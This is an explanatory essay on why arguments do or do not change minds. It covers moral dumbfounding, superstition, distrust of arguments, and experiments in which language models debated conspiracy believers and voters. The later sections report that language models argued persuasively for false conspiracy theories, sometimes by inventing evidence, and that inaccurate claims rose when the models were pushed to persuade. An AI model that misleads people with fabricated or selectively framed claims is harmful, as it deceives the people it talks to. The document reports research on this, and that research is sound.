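A correction could also backfire by making a false claim more familiar, since it usually has to repeat the claim it denies. In principle, people could later remember the claim and forget the denial. But Connor Desai and Reimers cite evidence that corrections work better when they explicitly repeat the falsehood than when they avoid it. Repeating it may help readers see which part of their account of the event has to change, and this benefit seems to outweigh the added familiarity.

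## Why an argument can go unanswered and still not convince

A correction takes away a reason for a belief, and an argument can also give a reason to believe the opposite. Yet people sometimes can't answer an argument and still don't accept its conclusion. Stubbornness may be one reason, and partisans do sometimes use reasoning to defend their side, but there are other explanations. The reasons people gave for a belief may never have been what supported it. They may see that an intuition is wrong and follow it anyway. Or they may have learned that, on some subjects, they can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

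### Judgments that come before reasons

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that people seldom reach moral judgments by reasoning. In his social intuitionist model, they feel at once that an act is right or wrong and look for reasons afterwards, usually because somebody has asked for them. They reason like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge deciding one.

| Link | What happens |
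|---|---|
| Intuitive judgment | People judge an act at once, without effort |
| Post hoc reasoning | They look for arguments that support this judgment |
| Reasoned persuasion | They put these arguments to others, who change their minds only if the arguments give them new intuitions |
| Social persuasion | The judgments of friends and allies influence them directly, without any argument |
| Reasoned judgment | They override an intuition by logic |
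| Private reflection | They think of something that gives them a competing intuition, for instance by imagining themselves in another person's place |

Haidt thinks the last two links, reasoned judgment and private reflection, are rare. If he is right, refuting someone's arguments usually doesn't change their judgment, because they made the judgment before they came up with the arguments. Even when logic leads someone to reject a strong intuition, he expects them to keep feeling it, much as visitors to a glass walkway tremble while saying that it is safe.

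Whether people's reasons come before their moral judgments or after them is hard to test. Elliot Turiel and others found that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and concluded that the belief explains the opposition. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief. The correlation fits both accounts, so researchers needed to take away people's reasons and see whether they kept the judgment.

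### The dumbfounding interviews

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes their five tasks. One was a dilemma about stealing a drug to save a life, which the researchers expected students to reason about calmly. Two were stories about incest and cannibalism. In the last two, students could drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach, or sign a paper giving the experimenter their soul after death. The researchers expected students to react strongly to the other four tasks but give few good reasons for their reactions.

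In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, decide to have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer argued against whatever reasons students gave for condemning them. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception. Many students ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

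The share of students who said the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end. The other 68 per cent still disapproved, but some may have had reasons they still believed, so they weren't necessarily all dumbfounded. In *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) points out that this small study was for years the only direct evidence of dumbfounding, and that it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

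### Reasons the interviewers ruled out

The interviewers treated the siblings' act as harmless because the story said so. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable its claims were from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

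In a second study, Royzman and colleagues ran the same interviews with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. Before the interviewer argued back, these 21 chose an average of two reasons from a list of five possible harms. After the interviewer told them to assume that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average fell to 0.3. None changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the original standard.

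Yet all 21 said afterwards that they still couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to withdraw them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. Many had also given reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address. An act can be wrong because it risks harm, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Some students also thought incest was wrong in itself.

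In the third study, the researchers looked for people who had no such reasons. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the siblings had done no harm and also that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Only four of these 14 disapproved of what the siblings did. When interviewers pointed out the conflict between their answers, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle, one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, and the fourth was the only one of the 53 students left dumbfounded.

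The study can't show that dumbfounding is as rare as this figure suggests, because 39 of the 53 participants had a possible reason to disapprove and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. Of the other 14, four disapproved at first and one still disapproved at the end. With so few people, the true rate among those without reasons could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

The study also leaves open whether people believed the act was harmful before they judged it wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from their feeling that an act is wrong, but argue that someone who sincerely believes in the harm still has a reason. This answers the charge that such people have no reasons, but it doesn't show that their judgment depends on those reasons. If the belief in harm depends on the judgment, disproving the harm may only lead the person to look for another reason.

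### Endorsing a reason and relying on it

*Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) objects that people can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. In its example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, and Pat says "exactly!", despite having already decided without that reason.

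They also object that Royzman's interviewers applied social pressure of their own. The four students who seemed dumbfounded had to explain an inconsistency to a researcher, which may have led some of them to make their answers more consistent.

McHugh and colleagues ran three online studies, the largest with 502 people. Participants judged what Julie and Mark did, read counterarguments, and then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with it, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounded. They then excluded people who had a reason to disapprove, using increasingly strict criteria for having one.

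| People excluded | People left | Dumbfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Those who endorsed a reason based on harm or norms | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Those who both endorsed such a reason and had mentioned it unprompted | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| The same, but harm counted only if they also applied it to other risky activities, such as boxing | 345 | 69 (20%) |

The last test is too strict, because someone can think that siblings shouldn't risk harming their relationship without thinking that boxers shouldn't risk harming each other. McHugh and colleagues grant that people may hold narrower principles about harm. Even so, nine people in the second row endorsed neither kind of reason, disapproved anyway, and admitted that they couldn't say why.

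The same data give the rationalists some support. Of the 84 people who endorsed neither kind of reason, 59 (70 per cent) said that nothing was wrong, compared with 66 (16 per cent) of the 418 who endorsed at least one. People's verdicts therefore usually match the principles they endorse, though the figures can't show which produced the other. The counterarguments reduced the number who rated the act as wrong only from 379 to 357.

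Dumbfounding thus seems real, but much less common than the first interviews suggested. *Just wrong?* (2023) reports it in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa, so it isn't limited to Western students.

The disapproval need not come from disgust, either. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, disgust no longer clearly predicted disapproval once the researchers accounted for whether people believed the relationship would survive unharmed. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people can't justify taboos because they have hardly ever heard anyone discuss them. They learn that incest is wrong from others who say so and change the subject. This would make dumbfounding less mysterious, because people know many facts whose evidence they never learned or have forgotten. A person who can't defend such a belief in an interview may still have got it from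 a reliable source.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Haidt allowed that philosophers might be an exception, because they train in reasoning and seem unusually good at it. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether this training makes moral judgments more stable by giving professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one dilemma, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, they can push a man into its path.

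Most people find pushing the man worse than diverting the trolley, and those who consider pushing first tend to judge diverting more harshly. The order of the cases doesn't affect whether either act is right, but it influenced the philosophers about as much as it did everyone else. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. In a later study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects even among philosophers who reported expertise on the subject, and encouraging them to reflect didn't remove the effects.

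The shift in principles is the more telling result. If the philosophers had derived their verdicts from settled principles, the order of the cases should not have changed those principles. Some of them apparently chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. Still, an order effect can involve reasoning. Someone who has condemned pushing the man, and then sees that diverting the trolley also kills one person to save five, may condemn that too in order to be consistent. They have reasoned their way to a conclusion that depends on which intuition came first.

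### Seeing the error and following the intuition

People who are dumbfounded still think they are right. In other cases, people agree that their intuition is wrong and follow it anyway. In 2016 the psychologist Jane Risen called this acquiescence. She argued that dual-process theories had wrongly merged detecting an error with correcting it. In the usual account, errors survive because people don't notice them, or notice them but lack the time or ability to find a better answer. Risen added a third possibility, that people know the better answer and don't adopt it.

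Her main examples are superstitions. In a 1986 experiment by Paul Rozin and others, people watched an experimenter fill two bottles with sugar, then chose which one to label as sugar and which as cyanide. They knew both bottles contained sugar, so no further argument could have given them new information, but they were still less willing to drink sugar water made from the bottle labelled as cyanide.

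In a 1994 study by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein, people often preferred to draw from a bowl with, say, 7 winning jellybeans in 100 rather than one with 1 in 10. Many said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more winning beans. In 2017, Daniel Walco and Risen asked people directly which choice was rational, and some identified it correctly and then chose the other.

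This is stronger evidence than the hesitation that often accompanies wrong answers, because a person can feel unsure without knowing what is wrong. To show acquiescence, experimenters have to get people to state the right answer.

Even then, a choice may not reveal a belief. If the prize is a dollar, taking a 9 per cent chance instead of a 10 per cent one costs a cent on average. *Intuitive Choices Lead to Intensified Positive Emotions* reports that people expect to enjoy a success more if they followed their intuition, and a little extra pleasure could easily be worth a cent. Risen proposed that people acquiesce when they lose little by ignoring reason compared with what they would lose by ignoring the intuition. The jellybean players said they felt they had a better chance, which suggests something more like belief, but it is less clear that they would have bet their savings on it. Acquiescence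 therefore explains why people wear lucky socks better than it explains why someone would sacrifice a lot for a belief they can't defend.

### When it is reasonable not to be moved

A person can also resist an argument they can't answer because they have good grounds to distrust arguments of that kind. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He used to read pseudohistory, including the work of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals.

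Reading other unorthodox authors freed Alexander. Each made a seemingly overwhelming case for a different origin of the story of Noah's Flood, such as the fall of Atlantis or a change in the Earth's orbit. The theories contradicted one another, so most had to be false, however well argued. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. If someone now gives him a brilliant argument against them, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

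Bayes's rule shows when this is right. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that they would meet a persuasive argument for it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. After they hear one, the probability should be

P(true | persuasive argument) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 = 0.14

Even if the argument seems flawless, it should raise the person's confidence in the claim only from 10 to about 14 per cent. The size of the increase depends on how often the person would find a false claim persuasive.

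| False claims that come with a persuasive argument | Belief after hearing one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 50% |

The last row could describe an expert, who finds the flaws in most bad arguments and so should take an argument seriously when they find no flaw in it. A novice and an expert can therefore hear the same argument, both fail to find a flaw, and reasonably end up with different beliefs. The novice in the middle row would need six independent arguments of this quality to think the claim more likely true than false, and six chapters of the same book wouldn't count as independent.

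A novice can learn more from a weak argument than from a strong one. If 60 per cent of false claims and 90 per cent of true ones come with a persuasive argument, a novice who gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true should lower that to under 3 per cent when its supporters have no persuasive argument.

Alexander's policy goes further than this calculation justifies. He says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument was right, but a person who learns nothing from an argument should keep their original estimate of 10 per cent, not drop to zero. A 10 per cent chance can matter a great deal if the claim is about a medicine or a flood defence.

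The policy also blocks true conclusions. If 10 of 100 surprising claims are true and the rates are the same as before, the person will hear persuasive arguments for 9 true claims and 54 false ones. Believing all of these arguments would give them 9 true beliefs and 54 false ones, and ignoring them all would give them neither. Ignoring them is the better of these two policies unless gaining a true belief is worth at least six times as much as avoiding a false one.

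A society of people who distrust arguments would have trouble discovering that something it takes for granted is wrong. Alexander accepts this, and is glad that some people never learn this distrust, even though he thinks they are also more likely to become followers of Velikovsky or terrorists. He also notes that distrusting arguments protects whatever a person already believes. Someone who grew up among astrologers will find the claim that astrology doesn't work strange. Deferring to experts helps only if a person can identify the experts, which may take the judgment they lack.

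Distrusting arguments in this way is different from refusing to follow the evidence. *Study examines what drives belief* (Lally, 2023) summarises a theory by Joseph Sommer and others that people can't simply choose to ignore evidence they accept. They can only avoid evidence or discredit it before it affects what they believe. Alexander discredits a whole class of arguments in advance. This is reasonable for pseudohistory, where he has seen many persuasive arguments fail, but someone who did it only for arguments they disliked would be rationalising.

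### Stated and felt conviction

People can also sincerely accept an argument and still find that its conclusion doesn't feel true. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes concluding from explicit arguments that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but being slower to take the idea seriously at a gut level. The danger felt more real once he saw more capable systems. He observes that other people often become more worried too when they try a new model such as GPT-4, even if they should have expected AI to improve.

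He argues that people who can predict such a change should make it now. A person's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance they will later put a risk at 20 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance they will put it at 5 per cent, should already put it at 17 per cent (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5).

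The rule applies only if the later belief would be a response to evidence. A person who expects a film about sharks to frighten them has no reason to avoid the sea beforehand. A lack of feeling may also reflect a well-founded distrust of long chains of argument, rather than an intuition that is out of date. One way to tell these apart is to ask what would change the feeling. If seeing an event would change it, and the person already expects that event, then their intuition has not yet adjusted to what they believe.

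## How much argument changes minds when it is tested

In the experiments on moral dumbfounding, counterarguments changed few verdicts. They challenged people's reasons but added little new information about the act. Arguments that supply facts, or that a listener can check step by step, often change more minds.

### Lenient with their own reasons, strict with others'

Psychologists usually treat reasoning as a way for people to improve their own beliefs and decisions, but belief bias and rationalisation suggest that reasoning often does this badly. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber propose that people evolved to reason so that they could persuade others and evaluate the arguments others give them. Because people depend on what others tell them, they are vulnerable to lies and mistakes. Listeners who can judge the reasons for a claim can accept a surprising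 truth from someone they don't fully trust, and can reject a falsehood even when they trust the speaker.

On this theory, people should be more lenient with their own reasons than with other people's. A speaker can start with a weak reason and improve it if somebody objects, while a listener who disagrees has a motive to look for flaws. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others tested this by having people justify their answers to logic problems and then evaluate arguments that seemed to come from someone else. One of these arguments was actually their own. Many of those who didn't recognize it rejected it, especially if it was for a wrong answer.

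This result supports the prediction about leniency more than the evolutionary explanation. People might fail to check their own arguments simply because they already believe the conclusion and want to save effort.

Mercier and Sperber also hold that reasoning relies on intuition. People see that "q" follows from "if p then q" and "p", but usually can't say why. In their view, an argument succeeds when the listener intuitively finds it a good reason for its conclusion. Haidt also thinks arguments work by producing intuitions, but he means intuitions about whether an act is right or wrong, which a person can have without judging any reason.

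### One correct member in a group

If listeners judge reasons well, one person with the right answer should be able to convince a group. This usually happens with logic puzzles such as the Wason selection task. Groups do much better than individuals because once one member has the answer and can explain it, the others tend to adopt it.

People in a group might adopt the right answer only because the member who proposes it sounds sure. Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested this in 2014. They gave people working alone a written argument against their answer that gave no sign of its author's confidence. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, while hardly anyone switched from right to wrong. People who had been confident were as likely to switch as people who had been unsure. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even when somebody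 else was more confident. Many of those who changed their minds could then solve similar problems alone, so they had understood the argument rather than just deferred to someone else.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) say that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. Puzzles are a favourable case, though, because a listener can check every step. Anyone can verify that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10 together. In an argument about who was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, most listeners have to take many of the facts on trust.

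### Conspiracy believers and a language model

Believers in a conspiracy theory often know more about it than the sceptics who argue with them, and different believers rely on different evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the counterarguments were too general. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), they used GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), to respond to each believer's own evidence.

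Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. An AI model summarised the theory, and participants rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Believers then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The model tried to talk some of them out of the theory and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest. All knew they were talking to an AI.

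| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after debating the theory | 21% | 19% |
| Fall in belief after an unrelated conversation | 1% | 3% |
| Difference between the groups, in points | 16.8 | 12.3 |

By these figures, believers in the first experiment started at about 82 on the scale and ended at about 65. After the debate, 27.4 per cent rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The debate therefore led about one believer in four to stop thinking their theory was probably true. Most of the others still believed theirs, but less firmly.

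Participants in the first experiment rated their theory again after ten days and after two months, and the researchers detected no return to the old belief. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original rating, the debate would still have lowered belief by 12.7 points.

Strong commitment reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Belief fell by 5.8 points among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, and by 10.6 points among those who believed in fraud in the 2020 presidential election. People also became slightly less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that the model had not mentioned.

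The main result is more secure than the exact figures, which come from the original analysis. In 2026 *Science* published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about the article, in which Phelan reported that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. Belief still fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect still lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

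### What made the conversations work

The conversations contained facts, but also courtesy, attention and the authority of a machine that seems to know everything. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied these elements. It reports that belief still fell when the model openly said it wanted to change people's minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it provided information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the model had to argue without presenting any counterevidence.

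Reasoning was also the only one of the model's strategies that statistically accounted for changes in belief. This evidence is weaker because the model chose its strategies in response to what people wrote, so it may have reasoned more with people who were already open to reasons. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to consider evidence against one's own views, did change their minds more.

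Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. A conversation in which a model addressed their claims reduced their confidence more than a bare statement that the claims were wrong. There was no significant difference between tailoring the arguments to people's values and tailoring the information. If people had merely been deferring to the model's verdict, the bare statement should have worked about as well as the conversation.

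A language model's arguments can reduce conspiracy beliefs even when people think they are talking to a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found this in a study where 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that such conversations work despite people knowing that they are talking to an AI, not because of it.

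Conversations with chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories soon after an event, when there is less established evidence to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter these theories as they emerge.

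### When the model argues for a falsehood

If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, a language model should persuade them more easily of true claims than of false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

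| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without instructions to be truthful, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for false theories as when it argued against them. People rated its arguments for a theory as stronger than those against, and said they had learned more from them. Much of the evidence for the theories was invented, so perhaps people had heard less of it before. About 23 per cent of the standard model's relevant claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5 per cent when it argued against one.

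People were more likely to change their minds dramatically toward the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. Most people who heard the case for a theory came to think it might be partly true, but were not fully convinced.

The instruction to be truthful worked partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it defended the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Even without the instruction, conversations whose claims were mostly accurate raised belief by about 11 points. So checking each claim would not be enough to protect a listener, who would also need to know what the model had left out.

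A fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite being instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

After the experiments, a model corrected the false claims it had made. In the first two experiments, people then believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start. The corrections came immediately, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without them.

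### Political opinions

Political opinions depend on values as well as facts, so an argument may have less to correct. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Afterwards, people agreed with the model's position 9.4 percentage points more, on average, than a control group did.

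Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. In the experiment that surveyed people again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the models different persuasive strategies. Providing plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, both worked less well than that basic instruction. Using personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

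Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that a model combining everything that helped would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of the average 5.6, and move opinions by 15.9 points instead of 9.4. At 0.3 points each, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. This is a rough estimate, because strategies that produced more claims may also have differed in other ways.

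When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the combination designed for maximum persuasion, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

Inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. But it makes little difference to a listener whether false claims are deliberate or the model has just run out of accurate ones.

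Support for political candidates changed less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and others in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. People who talked to a model that supported their own candidate hardly moved.

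These effects are larger than those of typical political advertising, but the researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people may choose to have a long political argument with a machine.

### Deliberation or deference

These results could mean that people thought about the arguments, or that they deferred to a confident speaker who always had more facts. Two findings count against deference alone. Conspiracy believers did not change their minds when the model's arguments contained no evidence, and simply telling them they were wrong was less effective than a conversation. If they had been deferring to the model's authority, its evidence should have mattered less.

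Costello and colleagues found that trust still made a difference. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a model less persuasive when they think it is politically biased. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong.

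The two explanations are compatible, because people can often judge what a claim would imply even when they can't check whether it is true. Someone might believe in a 9/11 conspiracy because they think the Twin Towers could only have fallen if their steel melted, and that jet fuel can't melt steel. They can see why it would matter if steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. But unless they know some engineering, they have to take the model's word that it does. People may therefore deliberate about what a claim implies while deferring to the model about whether it is true. This would explain why evidence is so persuasive, and why invented evidence works about as well as real evidence.

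The number of claims can also mislead people who evaluate each one sensibly. Suppose a claim chosen at random would multiply the odds of a conclusion by 1.2. Twenty independent claims of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and raise a probability of 50 per cent to 97 per cent. But a model arguing for one side leaves out the claims that favour the other. If it could find 20 such claims for either side, hearing the 20 it presents should leave the odds unchanged, so this is another case in which it is reasonable to distrust a persuasive argument.

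None of this proves that people deliberated in the strict sense of using working memory. To test that, researchers could give some participants a memory task during the conversation and see whether the conversation persuaded them less. The closest existing evidence is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactions designed to make people think about a message in more detail were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was much more persuasive than a 200-word message, but a nine-minute conversation can also contain more information.

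### From belief to conduct

Argument can change what people say they will do, though not always in proportion to how much it changes their beliefs. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, people wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after a conversation with a model, and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the model's arguments were against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.

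When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share of people who would post in its favour rose by only about 9, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may want to be surer of a claim before they repeat it in public. But they never had to post anything, so their real behaviour might have been different.

In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned students in large philosophy classes to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. According to campus purchase records, the students who studied the ethics of meat then bought it somewhat less often, while the other group's purchases did not change. The students who studied the ethics of meat were also more likely to say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

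The records avoid the risk that students say what their teachers want to hear. But they cover only food bought on campus, so some students may have eaten meat elsewhere instead. The study also could not separate the effect of the written argument from the effects of the discussion and an optional video. Some students may have bought less meat because their classmates disapproved of it, which would be closer to what Haidt calls social persuasion than to the effect of an argument.

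### Which beliefs moved, and for how long

| Belief | Average change after one conversation | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | 12 to 17 points lower | No detectable fading after two months in the first experiment |
| A conspiracy theory the person was unsure about (standard GPT-4o) | About 12 points higher or 13 lower, depending on the model's side | Unknown |
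| Opinions on British political issues | 9.4 points towards the model's side | 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Support for Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points towards the model's candidate | About a third after a month |

The changes in political opinion faded much more than the changes in conspiracy belief. This may be because people keep hearing political arguments from both sides, while someone who has learned why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy is wrong may seldom hear a reply. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the difference could also be due to the studies' different participants, questions and models.
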